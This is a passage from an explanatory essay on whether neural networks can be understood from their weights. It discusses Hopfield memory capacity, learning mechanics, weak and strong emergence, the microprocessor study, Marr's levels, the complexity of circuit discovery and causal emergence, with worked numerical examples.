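where s_i and s_j are the values of the two neurons in each pattern. To recall a pattern, one starts from a damaged version and updates one neuron at a time. If its weighted sum is positive, the neuron becomes +1, and if the sum is negative, it becomes −1.

Suppose eight neurons store two patterns. In pattern A, all eight are +1. In pattern B, the first four are +1 and the last four are −1. Neurons 1 and 2 have the same value in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2/8 = 0.25. Neurons 1 and 5 have the same value in A and opposite values in B, so the weight between them is 0. If the network starts in pattern A but with neuron 5 wrongly set to −1, neuron 5 receives a weighted sum of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from neurons 6, 7 and 8. It therefore returns to +1, and the network has recalled A. Without the connection between neurons 5 and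 6, the sum would be 0.5 and neuron 5 would still return to +1.

Hopfield proved that this process always comes to rest, using a quantity he called the energy:

E = −(the sum of J_ij · s_i · s_j over all pairs of neurons)

In the example, the energy is −1.5 at the start and −3 once neuron 5 has changed. A neuron changes only when it has the opposite sign to its weighted sum h, and each change lowers the energy by twice the size of h, here 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The network has a finite number of states, so the energy can't fall forever. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, notes that the proof requires equal weights in both directions and updates to one neuron at a time. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the network stops at the right memory, since some resting states are mixtures of several patterns.

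#### The capacity limit

In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 neurons stored 18 random patterns and perfectly recovered one of them from a version with 28% of its values reversed. Stored patterns interfere with one another, however. When N neurons store p patterns, each neuron in a correctly recalled pattern receives a signal of strength 1 and interference with a variance of about p/N, which grows as patterns are added. Recall breaks down at about p = 0.138N, or 55 patterns for 400 neurons.

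At that limit, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.37, so at first only about 0.4% of the neurons would change to the wrong value. But each wrong neuron adds to the interference that the others receive, and just above the limit the errors multiply until the network no longer resembles the stored pattern. The physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky derived the limit a few years after Hopfield's paper, using methods developed for disordered magnets. Their equations replace the N neurons with a few averages, such as the overlap between the network's state and the memory it is recalling.

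The figure of 0.138 is exact only for very large networks, random patterns, this rule for setting the weights, and updates without added noise. The eight-neuron example stored more because its patterns were specially chosen. Other rules can store nearly N patterns by some definitions of success. Newer versions of the network are related to transformers. One updates its state by the same formula as attention if the stored patterns serve as both the vectors used for matching and the vectors used for copying. In a transformer, these two sets of vectors usually differ, and the model doesn't keep repeating the update until its state stops changing, so Dehghani warns against treating the network and the transformer as the same.

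### A "mechanics" of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), 14 researchers argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. The theory would predict averages and other summary quantities during training, as mechanics in physics predicts motion.

One of its best-supported predictions concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. Near the bottom of a valley with sharpness S, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.1 and S = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights jump across the valley but get closer to the bottom. At S = 25 it is −1.5, and they move further away with every step. The boundary is S = 2/η, which is 20 in this example. In experiments with three designs of image network,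 the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η and stayed there. It stops rising because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues extended this explanation to predict the path of the weights in realistic networks. Their method covers training that uses all the data at every step, whereas language models train on a small random sample at a time.

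Other laws come from the symmetries that let different weights compute the same function. In the two-weight model y = a·b·x, for example, a² − b² stays constant during training if the steps are very small. Image classifiers trained for long enough tend to gather the last-layer activations for each class into a tight cluster, with all the clusters equally far apart. Theorists can derive this arrangement from the usual loss and a little weight decay.

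The theory has large gaps. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the design of the network, or explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks. It is also unclear why Adam works better than plain gradient descent for language models. Most of the models that theorists can solve completely are linear in either the inputs or the weights, and theorists have no general solution for networks that are nonlinear in both.

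### Why these laws don't reveal what a model knows

Such laws can help a developer choose starting weights or a learning rate, or estimate how much a memory network can store. Their predictions are the same for all networks with the same averages, so they are useful before training but don't show what a particular network has learned. Two Hopfield networks that each have 400 neurons and store 18 random patterns have the same capacity but may have no patterns in common.

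The same is true of language models. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are single tokens, and someone trains a second model on the same text with the two words swapped throughout. Apart from random variation, its loss curve, sharpness and best learning rate would match the first model's, because the swap only exchanges two labels. Yet if the first model had learned that the capital of France is Paris, the second would have learned that it is Rome. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts that learning mechanics can't answer questions of meaning by itself, and proposes combining it with mechanistic interpretability. Theorists have begun to study how training produces induction heads and the waves used in modular addition, which researchers first found by examining particular networks.

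## Whether a complete list of weights explains behaviour

Researchers who look for more than the weight file rely on an argument that they seldom write out in full:

1. The weights, the biases, the rule for computing activations and the input determine a network's output, or the probabilities from which a program draws it.
2. Anyone who has them can therefore predict the output by running the network.
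3. Predicting an output by running the network does not explain it.
4. An explanation therefore needs something that the list of weights does not contain.

The first three steps hold with some qualifications. The fourth is true in one sense and false in another.

### Testing the four steps

Chatbots often give different answers to the same prompt, which seems to contradict the first step. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, by the philosopher Vladimír Havlík, lists the sources of this variation. One is that the program deliberately picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Anyone who records the random numbers can repeat the choice.

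Rounding can also make a network's output vary. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. A complete micro-level description therefore has to specify the order of the additions too.

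The second step holds for one input at a time. It can't show that a language model never gives instructions for making a certain poison, because that claim covers more input texts than anyone could run through the model.

Suppose someone wants to know why Llama answers "February" when asked what month comes six months after August. A full record of the run would contain billions of multiplications but would not show which ones mattered. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 into a month. This explanation is much shorter and also covers weekdays and hours. With the full list of weights, one can answer any "what if" question by changing a weight and running the model again, but one has to know which change to try, and each run gives the answer for only one case.

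The explanation of "February" only selects and summarises facts about Llama's calculation that follow from its weights. In this sense the fourth step is false. Other explanations need outside facts. If one model answers that the capital of France is Paris and another answers Rome, the files can show how each arrived at its answer, but only a fact about France shows which is wrong.

### Weak and strong emergence

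People think of emergent phenomena as arising from underlying processes, yet somehow autonomous from them. These two features seem to conflict, and *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) tries to reconcile them. It defines a system's macro-level state as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rule and external conditions (such as its starting state), but only by simulating the system.

His main example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A pattern of five cells called the glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. On an otherwise empty grid it will therefore be 1,000 cells away after 4,000 steps, and nobody has to simulate all 4,000 to know this. Another five-cell pattern, the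 R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders irregularly. Bedau asks whether it grows forever, and says that as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the game. (It settles down after 1,103 steps, apart from the gliders that fly away.)

Bedau calls a state weakly emergent if every derivation of it is a simulation, even for a being that could calculate arbitrarily fast, so the definition does not depend on what anyone knows. Proving that a network's ability is weakly emergent therefore requires showing that no shortcut exists, and failing to find one isn't enough. The two-weight network stays on a plateau and then improves quickly, but a formula gives its state at any time, so its jump is not weakly emergent. Similarly, once Nanda and colleagues had worked out the algorithm used by the network that learned modular addition, they could predict nearly all its answers without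 running it. For most abilities of language models, nobody knows whether a shortcut exists.

In the version of strong emergence that Bedau takes from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, a strongly emergent property depends on the parts of a system, but no part has it. It also acts directly on the parts in a way that does not reduce to their effects on one another. Bedau accepts that this is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic". He also finds no active scientific research that uses the idea, since its defenders keep citing the same papers, which were about 25 years old when he wrote.

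If a network's behaviour were strongly emergent in this sense, some activation would have to differ from the value the arithmetic gives, and engineers would treat that as a hardware fault. Interpretability researchers routinely recompute activations from weights, and the results match apart from rounding. This leaves weak emergence as the serious option for a network's behaviour, which is compatible with reductive explanation. Whether a network could have experiences is a separate question.

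Critics complain that weak emergence is only a name for ignorance. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Epstein called it an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the two levels, and Wilson objected that the concept describes the limits of our knowledge rather than anything in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise classes weak emergence under unpredictability. Bedau's definition avoids this complaint in principle, because it concerns which derivations exist rather than which ones we know. But in practice people often call an ability emergent when they have no derivation of it. The complaint is fair in those cases, because the word doesn't help predict or explain the ability.

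### Impossible in principle, or difficult in practice?

Havlík argues that a model's abilities "cannot be deduced from the behaviour of individual neurons", which is a stronger claim than that derivations are missing. If he means neurons considered one by one, without their connections, the claim is true even of the exclusive-or network, because its hidden neurons would respond in the same way if the network computed ordinary "or". But a micro-level description includes the connections, and with them the deduction takes four lines of arithmetic. The abilities of a whole network can therefore sometimes be deduced from a micro-level description.

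As part of his evidence, Havlík cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting weight by about 10^−10 can affect the result of training as much as replacing all the starting weights. This sensitivity makes the final weights very hard to predict before training, but it doesn't make a finished network harder to analyse, because the file already contains those weights. Havlík compares such systems to the weather, which is chaotic but deterministic.

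He also points to nonlinear activation functions and to grokking. But the exclusive-or network is nonlinear too, and anyone can solve it by hand. On grokking, he writes that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce how a system generalises from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. Work by Nanda and colleagues counts against that claim. They replaced most of their network's neurons with short formulas that belong to a general method of addition, and the network worked almost as well as before. Their network was tiny and its task was known, so the result doesn't show that anyone can do the same for a language model.

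Havlík's best argument is an analogy with physics. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a theory that would derive scaling laws from the workings of networks, as statistical mechanics is supposed to derive the laws of heat from the motion of molecules. Havlík replies that the derivation in physics is itself disputed, because some philosophers think it needs information from the macro level. If they are right, explanations of networks may need such information too. But at least one macro-level law, the one for signal strength in wide random networks, follows from the arithmetic of neurons and the distribution of their weights.

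In some places, Havlík calls prediction "practically impossible" and suggests that Bedau's account might apply to neural networks, which would mean that one can derive their abilities by simulation. In others, he says that the two levels are irreducible to each other. His evidence supports the claim about practice, but he would need a proof that no derivation exists to support the claim about principle.

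### Full access to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how far complete access to a system can take researchers who don't know what to look for. They studied the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which is virtually identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Using a simulation of all 3,510 of its main transistors, they recorded each one while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience.

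Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), then fetches the next one. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a larger arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare each result with the chip's known workings.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed |
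|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling each transistor in turn | 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped one and 1,565 stopped none | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors responded strongly to brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting it |
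| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Inferring influence from timing | Some real connections | In Pitfall, the effect of one store (the accumulator) on others |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the clock and the read-write signal | How the chip processes information |

(The published counts for disabled transistors add up to 3,511, one too many.)

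None of the analyses recovered the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, or the hierarchy from transistors to adders. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data would not have helped, but not that the chip is impossible to understand. They would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and they would have known what to search for if they had used the knowledge that processors contain adders.

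An Atari console reads its games from a cartridge, so no transistor in its chip could store Donkey Kong. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, so it is more reasonable to look for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The chip is also much less redundant than a trained network. For 44% of its transistors, disabling that transistor alone stopped every game, whereas Llama can choose the word after "an" with any five of six neurons. Removing one part at a time can therefore make a chip's parts look more specialised than they are, while in a network it can hide how much a part contributes.

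Interpretability researchers can also do what Jonas and Kording wished for. Feucht and colleagues, for example, could limit Llama to addition problems and search for a known quantity, the sum. They also tested for causal abstraction by swapping internal states between runs, which Jonas and Kording did not do with the chip. The microprocessor study is therefore a stronger warning against reading meaning into correlations and the effects of removing single parts than against interpretability in general.

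In one respect the chip was easier to understand, because a small team had designed it in modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain. Gradient descent does not require a network to have such a hierarchy.

### Levels of explanation

The physicist Philip Anderson gave a well-known account of why knowing the parts may not be enough in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen passes through the base and back billions of times a second, so on average it spends equal time on each side. A sugar molecule is too large to turn inside out in this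 way, so it stays either left-handed or right-handed. The laws are almost exactly the same for both forms, so a chemist can't tell from the laws alone which form living things use.

Similarly, gradient descent applies the same rule to every neuron in a layer during training, and the random starting weights help determine which neuron takes on which role. Nobody could therefore work out a particular neuron's role from the learning rule alone. But Anderson's argument is weaker against a list of weights than against a list of laws, because the weights already include the results of that randomness.

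The neuroscientist David Marr was more specific about what else an explanation should contain. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The modular-addition network is a convenient illustration, because researchers can describe it at all three:

| Marr's level | What it describes | In the modular-addition network |
|---|---|---|
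| Computational | The problem that the system solves | Finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113 |
| Algorithmic | The representations and the steps | Rotations at five frequencies, combined and compared with each possible answer |
| Implementation | The parts that carry out the steps | The embedding, attention and 512 neurons, running on a computer |

In the preprint of their chip study, Jonas and Kording (2016) add that each level leaves several possibilities open at the level below. A network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Reordering the neurons, one of the weight symmetries, gives a different list of weights that carries out the same algorithm. The list of weights belongs to the lowest level, and working out the other two from it requires further analysis.

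A higher-level description can also leave out real behaviour. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems that people and language models have to solve, while neural networks describe how they approximate the solutions. They note that a change in capitalisation or a spelling mistake can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Someone who knew only the rule "refuse dangerous requests" would not predict this, and would need the lower levels to explain why the rule fails.

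#### New concepts for the same network

In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, Paul Humphreys offers another way to understand the gap between levels. Conceptual emergence occurs when people have to introduce a new way of representing something to understand it. The change is in the description, so it doesn't require a new force or property in the system.

Humphreys's example of such a change is a CT scan. The scanner's raw data form a pattern called a sinogram, which most people cannot read, and a mathematical transformation turns it into a picture of the body. He treats the hidden layers of an image classifier similarly. Researchers mapped the layers' activity back to pixels and found that the first layer represents edges and the next represents combinations of edges. He concludes that seeing how each layer builds on the one before undermines the original impression of emergence.

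Humphreys leaves open whether the readable representations belong to the network or are an artefact of the transformation. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders face the same problem. They can't check an interpretation of a network the way one can check a CT scan against the patient's body, so they have to test whether it correctly predicts what the network will do after an intervention or on new inputs.

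### Explaining a network by its training

Another proposal is to explain a network through its architecture, its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule, instead of looking for a short description of the trained network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that such a network is far easier to understand this way than through its neurons, and conjectured that the same may be true of brains.

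This kind of explanation works well for properties that many networks share. For example, models with a built-in copying mechanism form fewer induction heads. Inspecting one finished model would not have established this.

The training recipe is short only because it leaves out the data, from which a language model gets most of its knowledge, and the random starting values, which can determine whether a network learns a task. A complete recipe would include the data and all the random choices, but it would be longer than the list of weights, and finding out what it produces would require running the whole training process. Training can therefore explain why networks of a certain kind develop an ability, but an engineer who wants to know why one model gave a particular answer still has to look inside that model.

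### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

If an explanation is a selection from the list of weights, we can ask how much computation it takes to find a good one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this question mathematically for networks made of plain neuron layers in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One of their problems is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input.

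Trying every possible selection of neurons is infeasible, because a model with 442,368 neurons has 2^442,368 possible selections, a number with about 133,000 digits. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even if the search is restricted to shallow networks or accepts a circuit that is only close to the smallest size.

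The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit may then require a search through the inputs. The researchers think this difference partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a few examples often fail on others.

Some related problems are much easier:

- To find neurons that respond above a threshold to every example of a concept and below it to every counterexample, one only has to measure each neuron on each example.
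- To test whether an output survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a small set, one can try them all, as Shilov and colleagues did with six neurons. Forty neurons would have about a trillion combinations.
- To find a circuit with at least one neuron that it cannot do without, one can remove neurons in a fixed order until the output changes. By repeatedly halving the range in which the change must lie, one can find such a point in about 19 runs for 442,368 neurons, provided that removing all of them changes the output.

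The last method gives what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It may still contain thousands of unnecessary neurons, since only one of its neurons has to be necessary. They suggest that popular methods, which remove one component at a time, are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits but not the smallest ones.

#### Why the proofs may not apply to trained models

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every possible network (on the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution), but real networks might be easier. Training provides a precedent. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons can classify a given set of examples correctly (described in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026). Developers still train networks with billions of weights, avoiding the hard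 problem by using far more neurons than necessary and accepting some errors.

Circuit researchers can make similar compromises. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computing time grows only polynomially, roughly with the square of the number of layers it examines. Such a method can't guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network, but a larger circuit can still be a useful explanation.

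Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but say that the evidence so far is against it. They cite methods that disagree with one another and circuits that do not match the model's behaviour. This evidence shows that current methods often fail, but a better method might succeed on the same networks, so trained networks may not be among the worst cases. The proofs concern how long a search takes. A computer with unlimited time could find the smallest circuit by trying every one, so the difficulty of the search doesn't support strong emergence.

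### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that a macro-level description can do more than summarise, because it can capture causes better than the micro-level description it comes from. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi measured this with a quantity called effective information. One sets a system to each of its possible states equally often, lets it take one step, and calculates how much its new state reveals about the state one chose:

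EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state, given the chosen state)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p · log2(p), which measures uncertainty in bits.

For example, a system might have four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to any of those three with equal probability. Once in state 4, it stays there. Setting the system to each state equally often makes the next state equally likely to be any of the four, so the first term is 2 bits. The second term is the average of log2(3) = 1.58 bits for three of the states and 0 for the other, which is 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

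Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 as A and calling state 4 B gives a macro-level description in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. Setting the system to A and B equally often gives an effective information of 1 bit. This is higher than the value for the four separate states because grouping removes the randomness among the first three. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence.

However, the increase depends on how often each state is set. Setting the four original states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, but the second calculation puts it there only half the time. If both calculations put the system in A three quarters of the time, the macro-level value falls to 0.81 bits and the difference disappears. In *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised Hoel's account for relying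 on a distribution that does not come from the system itself. They also objected that an intervention such as "set the system to A" is ambiguous, because it could mean setting any of three different states.

A justification for Hoel's choice is that experimenters who want to know what a variable does often set each of its values equally often, however common those values are in nature. But the result then depends on the experimenter's choice of variables and interventions as well as on the system. Either way, the behaviour of A and B follows from that of the four original states, so causal emergence doesn't make the micro-level description incomplete.

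The measure also gives odd results for simple networks. A network that computes "and" has four possible inputs and outputs 1 for only one of them, so its effective information is 0.81 bits. Grouping the inputs into "both on" and "not both on" raises this to 1 bit. A network that computes exclusive-or already has 1 bit of effective information, and grouping its inputs into "same" and "different" doesn't change that. Both groupings give short, perfect descriptions of their networks, yet only the first counts as causal emergence.
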